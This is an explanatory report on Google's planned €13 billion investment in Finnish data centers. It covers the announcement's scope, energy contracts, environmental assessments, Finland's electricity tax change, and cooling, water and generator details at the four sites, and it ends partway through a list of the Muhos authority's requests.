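# Google's €13 billion data center investment in Finland

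## What Google announced

On 9 September 2026 Google announced plans to invest at least €13 billion in data centers in Finland during 2027 and 2028. It intends to expand its existing data center in Hamina, on the south coast, and build three new ones farther north, in Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. In its press release, Google (2026) called the plan its largest single investment in Europe and said the new infrastructure will run Search, Maps, YouTube and the AI assistant Gemini. Hamina is also one of Google's 43 cloud regions, the locations from which it rents out computing to other organizations. Nokia, the telecom operator Elisa and the City of Hamina are customers there. Google did not say whether it will also sell cloud services from the three new data centers.

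Preparatory work at Muhos and Kajaani has been stopped since October 2026, when the Finnish Supervisory Agency (LVV) called for a halt until the environmental impact assessments are complete, and Google has agreed to wait, Rahko reported in *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua* (2026). Police are investigating a suspected environmental crime at Muhos and aim to finish in 2027, according to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026).

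Besides the data centers, Google announced that it had signed a 22-year contract for electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant, along with new contracts for wind power and for a large battery near Kajaani. It promised €31 million over four years for education and economic growth in the four municipalities, including €10 million for research and innovation. It also said it would restore former forestry land beside the sites and pay for local energy projects, such as heat pumps and solar panels for low-income households. It forecast that construction would support more than 37,000 jobs nationwide.

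### Power, energy, contracts and permits

People often confuse the units for electrical power and energy. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity used or produced over time. Something running at 1 MW for an hour uses or produces 1 MWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

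A data center that draws 100 MW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 TWh. If its servers are sometimes idle and it averages only 70 MW, it uses about 0.61 TWh but still needs a grid connection that can carry 100 MW. Google gave the power of the battery near Kajaani, 94 MW, which is how fast it can deliver electricity, but not how long it can keep that up. The battery would hold 188 MWh if it could run at full power for two hours, or 376 MWh if it could do so for four.

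A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named producer on agreed terms. If a company agrees to buy 1 TWh a year from a wind farm for ten years at €50 per MWh, it pays €50 million a year. If the market price falls to €30, the company pays €20 million a year more than it would at the market price, and if the price rises to €80, it saves €30 million a year. The wind farm's owner knows the income ten years ahead and can borrow against it, which is the main reason such contracts can help get a plant built or renovated. The electricity goes into the common grid, not through a separate cable to the buyer's servers.

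An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the study and public hearing that a large project must complete before authorities can grant its permits. The developer first writes a plan of what it will study, called a program, and residents and authorities comment on it. The developer then carries out the studies and writes a report, and there is a second round of comments before the supervising authority gives its conclusion. The EIA gives permitting authorities information for their decisions but is not itself a permit.

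Google made its announcement early in this process, as Vaala shows. On 1 October, Salmela (2026) reported in *Vaalan datakeskuksesta on saatavilla uutta tietoa* that Tuike Finland, the Google project company developing the Finnish sites, had submitted its program to LVV. The assessment was therefore still at its first step three weeks after Google named Vaala as a site. The whole procedure easily takes half a year, according to *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* (Kallio, 2026).

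### What the €13 billion includes

Google described the €13 billion in two different ways on the same day. In the press release, it assigned the full amount to "digital infrastructure", by which it meant data centers, other supporting infrastructure and partnerships in the four municipalities. It then introduced clean energy projects and funds for nature and local communities with the words "in addition", which implies that they are not included in the €13 billion.

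Bikash Koley, a Google vice president responsible for infrastructure, described the investment's scope differently. In *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, Koley (2026) wrote of one investment "in digital infrastructure, clean energy projects and economic partnerships". He may have been including the €31 million program, which Google's press release calls "Economic Community Partnerships", but later in the post he introduced the €31 million with the word "also", which suggests it was separate.

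News reports also differed on whether the investment includes the energy projects. Lehto's Reuters report, *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power*, counts grid improvements, clean energy and battery projects among the investments. ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub* treats the energy deals as separate from the €13 billion.

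The discrepancy probably involves little money. The €31 million is about 0.24% of €13 billion, and Google will pay it over four years, two of which fall outside 2027 and 2028. Under a power purchase agreement, the buyer pays for electricity as the producer delivers it, so the agreement is not an investment in the ordinary sense. At the €50 per MWh assumed above, each terawatt-hour a year would cost Google €100 million over the two years, less than 1% of the €13 billion, so even several terawatt-hours a year would add only a few percent. The conclusion would change if Google had counted all 22 years of nuclear power at once, but nothing from Koley or in the press release suggests that it did. It is harder to tell how much the battery affects the total, because Google disclosed neither its price nor who will own it.

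The press release is the better guide of the two because it is more detailed and includes the words "at least", which Koley left out. On that reading, €13 billion is the minimum Google plans to spend on data centers and the things directly attached to them.

### What Google left out

Google did not say how the €13 billion will be split among the four municipalities or between construction and servers. It also did not give the computing capacity of the new data centers or say how much power they will draw, although it gave megawatt figures for the battery and for its Finnish wind contracts, which now total 629 MW.

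Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about 60% of its 2026 capital budget on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). The same proportions in Finland would mean roughly €7.8 billion for servers and €5.2 billion for buildings and networks. However, construction could take a larger share in Finland in 2027 and 2028 than it does across the company, because builders at a new site have to clear land, lay foundations and install electrical equipment before anyone can switch on a server. The split matters a great deal for Finland because Finnish firms can do much of the building work, while most of the chips will come from abroad.

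Outsiders also can't calculate the capacity from the size of the investment. TikTok plans to spend €1 billion on a data center in the Finnish town of Kouvola with an expected capacity of 150 MW, ITPro reported, or roughly €6.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, €13 billion would pay for 1,950 MW, or 780 MW if only the 40% for buildings and networks is comparable with TikTok's budget. The difference of more than a gigawatt comes from a single undisclosed percentage. Neither number is a usable estimate, because TikTok's budget may or may not include servers and the two companies may build quite differently.

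### How firm the plan is

Google wrote in its press release that it "plans to invest" €13 billion. It named nobody to whom it owes the money, accepted no penalty for spending less and set no dates for individual sites. Finnish politicians used firmer words in statements that Google published with the release. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo spoke of "Google's decision", and Minna Kärkkäinen, the mayor of Vaala, of an "investment decision". Google's management may well have decided to invest, but nothing in the announcement prevents it from changing its mind.

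Some arrangements around the plan are firmer. Google has signed contracts with energy companies, and the municipality of Muhos has a €26 million land-use agreement with Tuike Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026). Google has a looser agreement with Fortum, the majority state-owned energy company that owns Loviisa. Their memorandum of understanding states a shared intention to explore new power generation, possibly including new reactors.

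| What | Form | Sum disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in four municipalities, 2027–2028 | Stated plan | At least €13 billion |
| Education, research and growth in the four municipalities | Stated plan, over four years | €31 million |
| Land use in Muhos | Agreement with the municipality | €26 million |
| Nuclear power from Loviisa | 22-year PPA with Fortum | None |
| Wind power | PPAs with Valorem and Suomen Hyötytuuli | None |
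| 94 MW battery near Kajaani | Contract | None |
| New power generation, possibly nuclear | Memorandum of understanding with Fortum | None |

The contracts are some evidence that Google intends to go through with the plan, because a company that commits to buying nuclear power for 22 years expects to need a lot of electricity in Finland for a long time. The contracts are weaker evidence about the three new sites, since the existing data center in Hamina also needs power and Google intends to enlarge it.

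The schedule looks less certain than the amount. Google has already postponed felling trees at Vaala by a year (Pekki, *Muhoksen tapauksen jälkeen Google siirsi Vaalan hakkuita vuodella*, 2026). Documents that the Finnish news agency STT obtained through an information request show that people at Google worried that following the authorities' instructions would cause delays (Uusitalo, *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa*, 2026). LVV allows design work to continue during the halt (Demokraatti, *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa*, 2026), so Google need not lose all of that time. But the investment period is only 24 months, and if the halt lasts through the winter, which Kallio thought possible, it will use up the first few months at two of the four sites. Google would then have to build faster later, spend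 more in Hamina, or spend part of the €13 billion after 2028.

### The size of the sum

Google's planned €13 billion is thirteen times what TikTok plans to spend in Kouvola. Google calls this its largest single investment in Europe, and Lehto repeated the claim to Reuters. The claim depends partly on Google counting spending in four municipalities over two years as one investment, when it could have announced each site separately. A fair ranking against Google's plans in other European countries would compare annual sums that count the same things.

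The Finnish plan is small relative to Alphabet's budget. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to €6.5 billion a year, or about $7.6 billion at the exchange rate Lehto used. Alphabet expects capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, a forecast it reaffirmed on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). One year of the Finnish plan is therefore a little under 4% of Alphabet's expected capital spending for 2026. The share will probably be smaller in 2027, since management told investors to expect a further increase in spending, S&P Global reported.

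In July Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast, previously $180 billion to $190 billion, by $15 billion, about as much as the entire two-year plan for Finland. Spending has also sped up through the year. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion from July to September, more than double the $24.0 billion it spent in the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). At that pace it spends the equivalent of €13 billion in 27 days.

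Alphabet can afford to build in Finland, and a delay there would hardly show in its accounts. The project would also carry little weight if Alphabet decided to cut its budget. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business brought in, and Rijo found that it covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Alphabet has shown no intention of slowing down, and it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to meet its forecast. But it now relies partly on lenders and new shareholders to pay for its data centers. If they became less willing to fund it, Alphabet could postpone sites that are only planned more easily than it could get out of contracts it has signed.

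## Why data centers are coming to Finland, and the dispute over electricity tax

Cheap and clean electricity, a stable grid, clean water and a cool climate explain most of the recent interest in building data centers in Finland, according to *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi sähkön ja eräiden polttoaineiden valmisteverosta annetun lain* (2025), the Finnish government bill that ended the sector's electricity tax reduction. Sweden and Norway have the same advantages, but from 2023 to mid-2026 Finland taxed data centers' electricity much less than either of them did. The government and the industry disagree about how much the lower tax mattered.

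### What lowers the cost

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In warm countries, operators have to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Finland's average annual temperature is below 6°C, according to *Finland Data Center Market*, a market forecast for 2025–2030, so operators there can cool with outside air for much of the year. Google cools its Hamina data center with seawater from the Gulf of Finland (Hong, 2026, *Meet the data center capital of Europe*).

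Engineers measure the saving with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. With 100 MW of servers, a data center with a PUE of 1.5 draws 150 MW and one with a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW. At €50 per MWh, the 30 MW difference costs about €13 million a year. An operator can also sell the heat from its servers to a district heating network, which many Finnish towns have.

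The price of the electricity itself matters even more. *The data centre boom in Finland and its grid implications* (Manner, 2026) showed that the Finnish price, including taxes, averaged 6.23 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or €62.30 per MWh, from January 2025 to mid-2026. If those taxes are the 25.5% value-added tax, which businesses normally get back, the average before tax was about 5 cents per kWh, or €50 per MWh.

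Prices vary widely around the average. The lowest price in Manner's data is −2.14 cents and the highest is 82.19 cents. A data center drawing 100 MW would have paid about €6,200 for an hour at the average price and about €82,000 for the most expensive hour. Much of this variation comes from wind power. In 2026 Finnish wind farms produced 2,241 MW on average, but their output ranged from zero to 7,635 MW. A data center that runs around the clock can't buy only in the cheap hours, so it benefits from the low average and may want a long-term contract to protect it from the peaks.

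Low-carbon electricity saves money for a company that has promised to cut its emissions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Invests 1 billion Euros in Finnish Data Center*, Google aims for net zero emissions by 2030 and said in 2024 that its Hamina data center already ran on 97% carbon-free energy. On a grid that depends on coal or gas, Google would have to pay for more new clean production to reach the same share.

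Cheap land saves Google little. Good News from Finland's *Two potentially major investments move forward in Finland* reported that Google got permission to buy about 1,400 hectares of state forest in Kajaani and Muhos for €27 million, or about €19,000 per hectare. The total price is 0.2% of the €13 billion investment. Finding that much land near a strong grid connection is more valuable. The Muhos site is to get its power from a substation on the 400-kilovolt network, the highest voltage in the Finnish grid, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Google*.

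Such connections are scarce in the older European markets. The Next Web's *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* reports that nearly two-thirds of Europe's new data center capacity is now going outside Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where developers face grid queues and a shortage of land. Waiting is expensive for a company whose chips lose value within a few years. Finland's advantage in grid access may be shrinking, though. *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in October that, under new rules, data centers of 10 MW or more lose their first-come, first-served place in the queue unless they generate power locally.

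Developers also face few national hurdles. They need no specific license for a data center, Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (2026) reported in July, though they need zoning and building permits from the municipality. The government has drafted a law that would require approval for foreign investors' projects. Antti Kaikkonen of the opposition Centre Party wants national permits for all new data centers because "no one is really looking after the overall picture" at the moment, according to Euronext's *Finland risks strained power supply after Google AI deal, opposition warns*.

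Finland's main disadvantage is its distance from most European users. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which hardly matters for a search or a chatbot's answer but matters for some financial and industrial systems. Operators also want several separate routes, so that one broken cable doesn't cut them off. About three more submarine cables should be in service by 2027, according to Arizton's *Finland Data Center Market*, and the network company GlobalConnect plans to triple data capacity along about 1,250 kilometers of fiber between Stockholm, Oslo and Helsinki.

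### How large the boom is

Finland had 285 MW of data center capacity in operation in June 2026, about half of it Google's, by the count of Manner, a professor at Aalto University. Developers planned another 7,777 MW, or 27 times as much. Manner divided the plans by how far they had come:

| Stage in June 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Investment decision made, or start of operations known (by the end of 2027) | 2,446 MW |
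| Planning (by the end of 2029) | 3,310 MW |
| Feasibility study | 2,020 MW |

Less than a third of the total is therefore close to settled. Developers often study sites in several countries and build in only one, and they tend to ask for more power than they will need at first to avoid reapplying when they expand. Manner's data also predate Google's announcement by almost three months, and some projects will have changed stage since.

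VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research center, expects much less than 7,777 MW. Tara (2026) reports in *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* that VTT, in a study published by the Finnish Data Center Association, estimated that capacity will grow from about 450 MW in 2026 to between 1,953 and 3,368 MW in 2030. The starting figure is higher than Manner's, perhaps because VTT counted installed capacity and Manner counted what was running. VTT's high estimate would cover everything Manner counts as decided and about a tenth of the rest. Its low estimate implies that more than 900 MW of the "decided" projects will come after 2030 or not at all. An industry association has little reason to publish a forecast that is too low, so the 7,777 MW is best read as hoped-for capacity.

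VTT estimated the construction investment at €16.5 billion to €32 billion. Both ends of that range work out to about €11 million per added megawatt, compared with €6.7 million for TikTok's data center in Kouvola.

In Fortune, Hong gave a larger figure of over $30.2 billion for investments in Finland by Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Hong gave no breakdown, but three sums in the article add up to $30.2 billion: $15.1 billion from Google, $1.1 billion for TikTok's new data center, and $14 billion for Project Clover, TikTok's ten-year program to keep European users' data in Europe. Clover covers the whole continent. It also includes TikTok's Finnish data center, so the total probably counts the $1.1 billion twice. The total includes nothing for Microsoft. Without Clover, the sum for Finland is $16.2 billion, 93% of it from Google.

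Microsoft is building its first Finnish group of data centers in the south of the country, and Fortum will feed their waste heat into district heating. In June 2026, Microsoft also signed a preliminary agreement to buy about 190 hectares on the west coast, but it has not yet decided what to build there.

Smaller towns have projects too. In Forssa, earthworks have begun for what would be Finland's largest data center, which could use about 8% of the country's electricity if completed, according to InternetUA's *У Фінляндії зростає критика дата-центрів через споживання електроенергії* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

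| How far along | Projects |
|---|---|
| Builders at work | Microsoft in southern Finland; Forssa; one data center in Lahti |
| Company has announced a sum | Google, at least €13 billion; TikTok, €1 billion |
| Proposal, land deal or permit application | Microsoft on the west coast; a second data center in Lahti; Janakkala |

### How the electricity tax changed

Finland has two classes of electricity tax. Households and most services pay the general rate of 2.24 cents per kWh. Manufacturers, professional greenhouses and some other heavy users pay 0.05 cents, the EU minimum, according to the IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II*. EU law treats the difference as state aid.

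Data centers above 5 MW became eligible for the low electricity tax rate in 2014. In 2022 Finland lowered the threshold to 0.5 MW and generally required newcomers to reuse their waste heat or, if that was not feasible, meet a limit on power usage effectiveness (PUE). Fifteen data centers bought electricity at the low rate in 2024. The Finnish government calculated that they used about 1.3 TWh and saved about €30 million.

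The decision to end the reduction began in spring 2025, when the government abandoned a plan to raise value-added tax on sweets and chocolate and looked elsewhere for the €83 million a year it would have raised. On 10 April the Finance Ministry proposed moving data centers and mines to the general electricity tax rate, which would raise an estimated €58 million, as Bloomberg Tax's *Finland Floats Hike in Electricity Tax for Data Centers, Mines* (2025) reported. The ministry received 125 responses, almost all asking it to withdraw the proposal.

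The coalition then argued about data centers for months and put the mines into a separate bill. MTV Uutiset reported that members of Prime Minister Orpo's National Coalition Party worried that Google would abandon Kajaani and Muhos. The government settled the matter on 10 October 2025 and sent the bill to parliament on 23 October. The same day, it promised a new form of support for data centers that benefit the economy.

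According to Baxtel, Google put off its final investment decision, citing the need for "regulatory stability". Kavanagh (2025), in *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*, reported the pause in November. The experts whom members of parliament heard on the bill included Google's country manager, Antti Järvinen.

On 5 December 2025, the Finnish Parliament's Finance Committee backed the bill without changes in its report, *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp*. That day, ministers outlined the promised support, which would refund part of qualifying data centers' electricity tax for ten years and cost the state no more than €30 million a year. Parliament passed the law later that month, and the general rate has applied since 1 July 2026.

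The refund was supposed to start on the same date, but the government dropped it on 1 September 2026, before it took effect. Finance Minister Riikka Purra said Finland's appeal to data center investors did not depend on tax subsidies, according to The Star's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). Google announced its €13 billion plan eight days later.

Baxtel gave the change as €0.0006 to €0.0225 per kWh, slightly more than the rates in the law. The difference is a fee for Finland's emergency stockpiles, which buyers pay along with the tax. It was 0.013 cents per kWh in both classes, and a bill before the Finnish Parliament proposed raising it to 0.085 cents. The energy company Vaasan Sähkö already lists the higher fee in Vaasan Sähkö's *Electricity tax*. For a data center that draws 100 MW all year, the yearly bill is:

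| | Low rate | General rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax only | €0.44 million | €19.6 million |
| Tax and the old fee | €0.55 million | €19.7 million |
| Tax and the new fee | €1.18 million | €20.4 million |

The tax change costs such a data center €19.2 million a year whichever fee applies. It adds €21.90 per MWh to electricity that costs about €50 per MWh before tax, which is a large increase. The added tax is smaller relative to the cost of construction. Each year it equals 1.7% of that cost at VTT's figure of €11 million per megawatt, or 2.9% at TikTok's €6.7 million.

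### The arguments over the tax

The government wanted the revenue and feared the cost of the reduction if the boom continued. It estimated that the change would bring in €47 million a year at 2026 levels and €74 million in 2029. If the low rate had stayed and developers had built 3,000 MW of new data centers running at two-thirds of capacity, the state would have given up another €380 million a year. Without any decision to expand it, a tax reduction that cost €30 million in 2024 could have become one of the larger business subsidies in the budget.

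It also argued that companies should choose sites for reasons other than tax, so that data centers are built where they create the most value. Most of the equipment comes from abroad and few people work in a finished data center, so the government thought Finland gained little relative to the size of the investment. The old condition about waste heat had also become less useful, because EU rules now require data centers above 1 MW to reuse their heat where feasible, and a subsidy shouldn't pay companies for something the law already requires.

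Sweden and Norway ended their electricity tax reductions for data centers in 2023, before Finland did. In 2025 data centers paid a tax of about 4.0 cents per kWh in Sweden, or 3.1 cents in some northern municipalities, and about 1.3 cents in Norway. Sweden planned to cut its rate by about 0.7 cents in 2026. Assuming the cut applied throughout Sweden, Finland's rate of 2.24 cents is about a cent below the usual Swedish rate but only 0.2 cents below the northern one. Google's three new sites are in the part of Finland where northern Sweden is the obvious alternative, so Finland's tax advantage for them has almost disappeared.

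Industry groups objected both to the change and to the way the government made it. Teknologiateollisuus, the technology industry's association, called the one-week consultation unreasonably short in its *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle* (2025) and said the ministry would have no chance to take the replies into account. Others complained that tax policy had become unpredictable, a serious problem for companies that build for decades. The record supports this complaint, since Finland widened access to the low rate in 2022, proposed ending it in 2025, promised a refund six months later and withdrew the promise in 2026.

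The industry argued that Finland would lose far more in investment than it gained in tax. The threat of the increase had already stopped some projects by April 2025, according to the energy companies' association, whose members sell electricity to data centers (Seppänen, 2025, *Energiateollisuus ry:n lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle*). Losing the tax break could also frustrate Finland's ambition to become the most attractive low-cost Nordic country for data centers, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland government tax proposal worries datacentre investors*. Data center companies also thought it unfair to pay 45 times as much tax as a factory using the same amount of electricity. The Finnish Parliament's Finance Committee answered that official classifications count data centers as a service, and services pay the general rate.

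The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres pointed to Sweden, where it said growth slowed after the government cut its incentives. One country's slowdown is weak evidence, since Swedish developers had other problems, including access to the grid. But the Finnish government conceded that Finland's lower tax may have contributed to the growth in investment plans after 2023. It also said nobody could estimate precisely how many projects the tax increase would drive away, and gave only an illustration in which Finland lost 300 MW.

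The Social Democrats, then in opposition, proposed a compromise under which data centers would keep the low rate if they reused heat, employed researchers and cut their consumption when electricity was scarce. The government had already rejected similar ideas in its October bill, arguing that more conditions would make the tax very complicated and that operators could already earn money by helping to balance the grid.

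Google's announcement supports the government's position. The company had delayed its decision because of the tax, got neither the low rate nor a refund, and announced its largest European investment anyway. Google must have prepared most of the plan while the refund was still on offer, but losing the refund changed little for a project of this size. A gigawatt of data centers running all year pays €192 million more under the general rate than under the low one, and the refund would have returned at most €30 million to the whole industry. In 2025, Google may have wanted most of all to know what the rate would be, even if it turned out to be high.

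Google's decision to invest is weaker evidence of what other companies will do. Google already had land and 15 years of experience in Hamina, and it can bear a cost that might deter a smaller company that rents out server space on thin margins. TikTok announced its new data center in April 2026 and Microsoft its land deal in June, when both could still expect some support. The companies that chose another country made no announcement in Finland, so nobody can count them.

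The electricity tax rate could change after Finland's parliamentary election in April 2027. The Social Democrats, who voted to reject the increase, lead the polls, according to Euronext. Google could therefore face a different rate before it has finished spending the €13 billion.

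## The four sites and how they work

Google has run a data center in Hamina since 2011. The other three sites, Muhos, Vaala and Kajaani, were still at the preparatory stage in September 2026. Google's *Muhos, Finland* (2026) and *Vaala, Finland* (2026) describe the work at those two sites as "preliminary infrastructure development". Most public information about the new sites comes from their environmental impact assessments (EIAs), in which the developer must describe what it wants to build.

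### Hamina

Google bought a former paper mill on the coast in Hamina in 2009 and opened a data center there two years later. By its own count, it had invested €3.5 billion in the site by May 2024, and it then announced another €1 billion. Google now plans to spend €13 billion in two years, nearly four times what it put into Hamina in the first 15 years.

The Hamina data center lies about 4.5 km southwest of the town center and covers about 175 hectares, according to the environmental impact assessment (EIA) program for an expansion (Vuorela, 2023, *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi*). In January 2023 Google had permits for seven server buildings but had not yet built the seventh. It was planning four more over 10 to 15 years, two of them on land it had bought from the City of Hamina in June 2022. A building can be 100 meters wide and 350 meters long, about the area of five football pitches.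 The four planned buildings are probably the Hamina expansion that Google now refers to.

Seawater cools the servers in two ways. In buildings 1 and 2, pumps push cold water from the Gulf of Finland through heat exchangers, where a thin metal wall separates it from the data center's own cooling water. Heat passes through the metal, and the warmed seawater flows back into the sea. Buildings 3 to 7 have cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the air. Towers need much less water, because evaporating one liter removes about as much heat as warming 90 liters by 6.5°C.

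Google's permits allow it to take 80 million cubic meters of seawater a year and release 2,200 terajoules of heat into the sea. That is about 611,000 MWh, or the output of a 70 MW heater running all year. If Google reached both limits, it would return the water about 6.5°C warmer. Vuorela expected the same limits to be enough for all eleven buildings, presumably because the new ones would use cooling towers or air.

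### What 80% of Hamina's heat means

Google also sends, or plans to send, heat to the town through a heat recovery project with the local utility, Haminan Energia. In such a system, a heat exchanger transfers heat from the cooling water to a separate water circuit before the cooling water reaches the sea or the towers. If the water in the separate circuit isn't hot enough for the town, an electric heat pump raises its temperature. The hot water then goes into the district heating network, a closed loop of pipes with a heat exchanger in each customer's building, and comes back cooler to be heated again.

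The heat pump often matters because heat from a data center can be too cool for district heating. Water leaves a district heating plant at 70–120°C, while data center heat can be 25–80°C, according to *Muhoksen datakeskuksen hukkalämmön hyödyntäminen* (Pellikka, Karppinen and colleagues, 2026), a student report from Oulu University of Applied Sciences for the municipality of Muhos.

Google expects the project to meet about 80% of the heat network's annual demand, which is different from reusing 80% of the servers' heat. If the network in Hamina, a town of about 19,000 people, delivered 100,000 MWh a year, Google would supply 80,000 MWh, an average of 9 MW. That would be only 13% of the heat it may release into the sea, so it could still have to dispose of most of its heat.

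A source that supplies 80% of the year's heat may supply a smaller share on the coldest day. Pellikka and colleagues studied a case in Muhos with a peak heat demand of 20 MW and a yearly demand of 54,000 MWh, which averages about 6 MW. Because the peaks are short, a heat pump plant with a capacity of about half the peak demand can cover most of the year's demand, and boilers can supply the rest during hard frosts.

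Vuorela said the heat project was for the existing buildings and that Google would carry it out even if it built nothing more in Hamina. The new buildings could join later.

### The land in the north

Google got permission to buy roughly 1,400 hectares of state forest in Muhos and Kajaani from Metsähallitus, the state enterprise that manages Finland's public forests. In Vaala, Google has about 900 hectares next to the Nuojua substation. Its page about that site doesn't list the seller or the price.

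The three sites together are about 13 times the size of the Hamina site. The Muhos and Kajaani assessments cover a total of only 976 hectares, so the state land probably includes at least 400 hectares that Google has no published plans to build on.

| | Hamina | Muhos | Kajaani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 175 ha | 571 ha | 405 ha |
| Server buildings | 7 with permits, 4 more planned | 9 | 8 |
| Area per building | 16 ha | 63 ha | 51 ha |
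| Water, if water-cooled | Up to 80 million m³ a year, from the sea | About 20 million m³ a year, from a river | About 20 million m³ a year, from a lake |
| Date of EIA program | January 2023 | September 2025 | June 2025 |

Some of the extra space is for facilities that Hamina already had or doesn't need. In Kajaani, Tuike Finland plans its own substation, a treatment plant for the cooling water, settling ponds for rainwater and three office buildings. Some of it is spare land, which is cheap in the north.

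Much less information is available about Vaala. Google's September page gives no number of buildings, cooling method or opening date, and is mostly about restoring commercial forest and improving access for hikers and other visitors. Such details belong in the EIA program that Tuike Finland had submitted by 1 October.

### One design for Muhos and Kajaani

The Kajaani site is in Otanmäki, a former mining village south of Lake Oulujärvi and about 30 km from the center of Kajaani. The nearest houses are about 150 meters from the site's boundary. The Muhos site is between the River Oulujoki and a railway, about 4 km from the center of Muhos. It has 18 permanent homes and 15 holiday homes within a kilometer. Tuike Finland is considering the same two cooling systems and the same two building schedules for both sites.

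Water cooling would work much like the towers in Hamina, according to Tuike Finland's *Palvelinkeskus, Kajaani-Otanmäki* (2025). A closed loop of water carries heat from the server halls to a heat exchanger outside. A second loop picks up the heat there and runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and the rest cools and goes around again. Pumps draw replacement water from the lake. About 70% of this water evaporates, and the rest returns to the lake through a separate pipe, at most 1°C warmer than the lake.

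Evaporation leaves salts and other dissolved substances behind, so if 30% of the water is returned, as Tuike Finland's own percentages indicate, their concentration more than triples before treatment. Tuike Finland described the returned water as slightly more concentrated than lake water. The treatment plant may remove some of these substances, along with any chemicals that Google adds to keep the towers clean. Tuike Finland left that assessment for the EIA report.

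Air cooling replaces the tower with a closed air cooler, supported by chillers. It needs far less water but more electricity, and Tuike Finland hasn't said how much more.

Tuike Finland first put Kajaani's maximum water use at about 40 million cubic meters a year. During the hearing, at a public meeting in August 2025, its consultant corrected this to 20 million, according to *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), a statement by Kainuun ELY-keskus, the regional authority then supervising the assessment.

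Residents at the meeting said that Vuottolahti, the bay where Google wants to put its pipes, is too shallow and holds too little water, and they feared that the water level would fall. The lake as a whole can easily spare the water. If 14 million cubic meters evaporate each year, the lake would lose a layer less than 2 cm deep across its roughly 900 square kilometers, before rivers refill it. The residents' concern about the bay is more serious, because currents, ice and water quality could change there even if the lake's level hardly moved. They suggested putting the pipes farther out in the lake and asked about taking water from the closed mine.

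In Muhos, taking 20 million cubic meters of water a year would average 0.6 cubic meters per second, from a river that carries roughly 250. The fisheries authority agreed that the intake would be small but warned that its effects could combine with those of the hydropower plants, which already make the flow rise and fall sharply.

Fortum, which owns those plants, welcomed the data center in comments published by Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus (2025) but preferred air cooling at both sites. It has a commercial interest, because water that evaporates in a cooling tower can't drive a turbine. It was also concerned about a fish farm beside its Montta plant. The farm raises salmon and trout for restocking the river and the sea. It already struggles to keep them alive when the river is warm, and any extra heat would make that harder.

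### Backup generators and the building schedule

Finnish law requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA) for power plants that can burn fuel at a rate of 300 MW or more. These data centers need one because the backup diesel generators at each site would together exceed that limit. A diesel generator turns roughly 40% of its fuel energy into electricity, so burning fuel at 300 MW produces about 120 MW of electricity. Tuike Finland wrote that the generators at Kajaani would far exceed the limit.

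The generators would rarely run. Tuike Finland expects to test each one for 5 to 10 hours a year and to store enough diesel for 24 hours of operation. In Hamina, Vuorela expected most effects of the enlarged data center to stay within about 500 meters, except for exhaust during a complete power cut, when all the generators would start at once. Noise could then also be significant for the nearest homes. Hamina's eighth building would take the site's oil storage past 2,500 tonnes, the point at which stricter EU rules on major accidents apply.

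One server building in Kajaani takes about two and a half years to construct. All eight will take 15 to 20 years if Google builds them one at a time, or 6 to 10 if it builds several at once. Even one building takes longer than Google's announced investment period of 2027 and 2028. If Google had started one in January 2027 and continued without a halt, it would have finished in mid-2029. Hamina's buildings take one to two years each, so Hamina is the most likely place for new servers to start up before the end of 2028.

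Tuike Finland planned to submit its EIA report for Kajaani at the end of 2026 and expected the procedure to end in early 2027. After the report is submitted, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the authority then has up to two months to reach its conclusion. If the report is submitted in late December, the assessment could last until April. Muhos entered the procedure almost three months after Kajaani.

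### What the authority found missing at Muhos

On 28 November 2025 the regional authority accepted the Muhos program in its main features, but it asked for a long list of additions, set out in Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025). Google has to supply these in the EIA report:

- the ground area, floor area and height of the buildings, and the height of the cooling towers and generator chimneys
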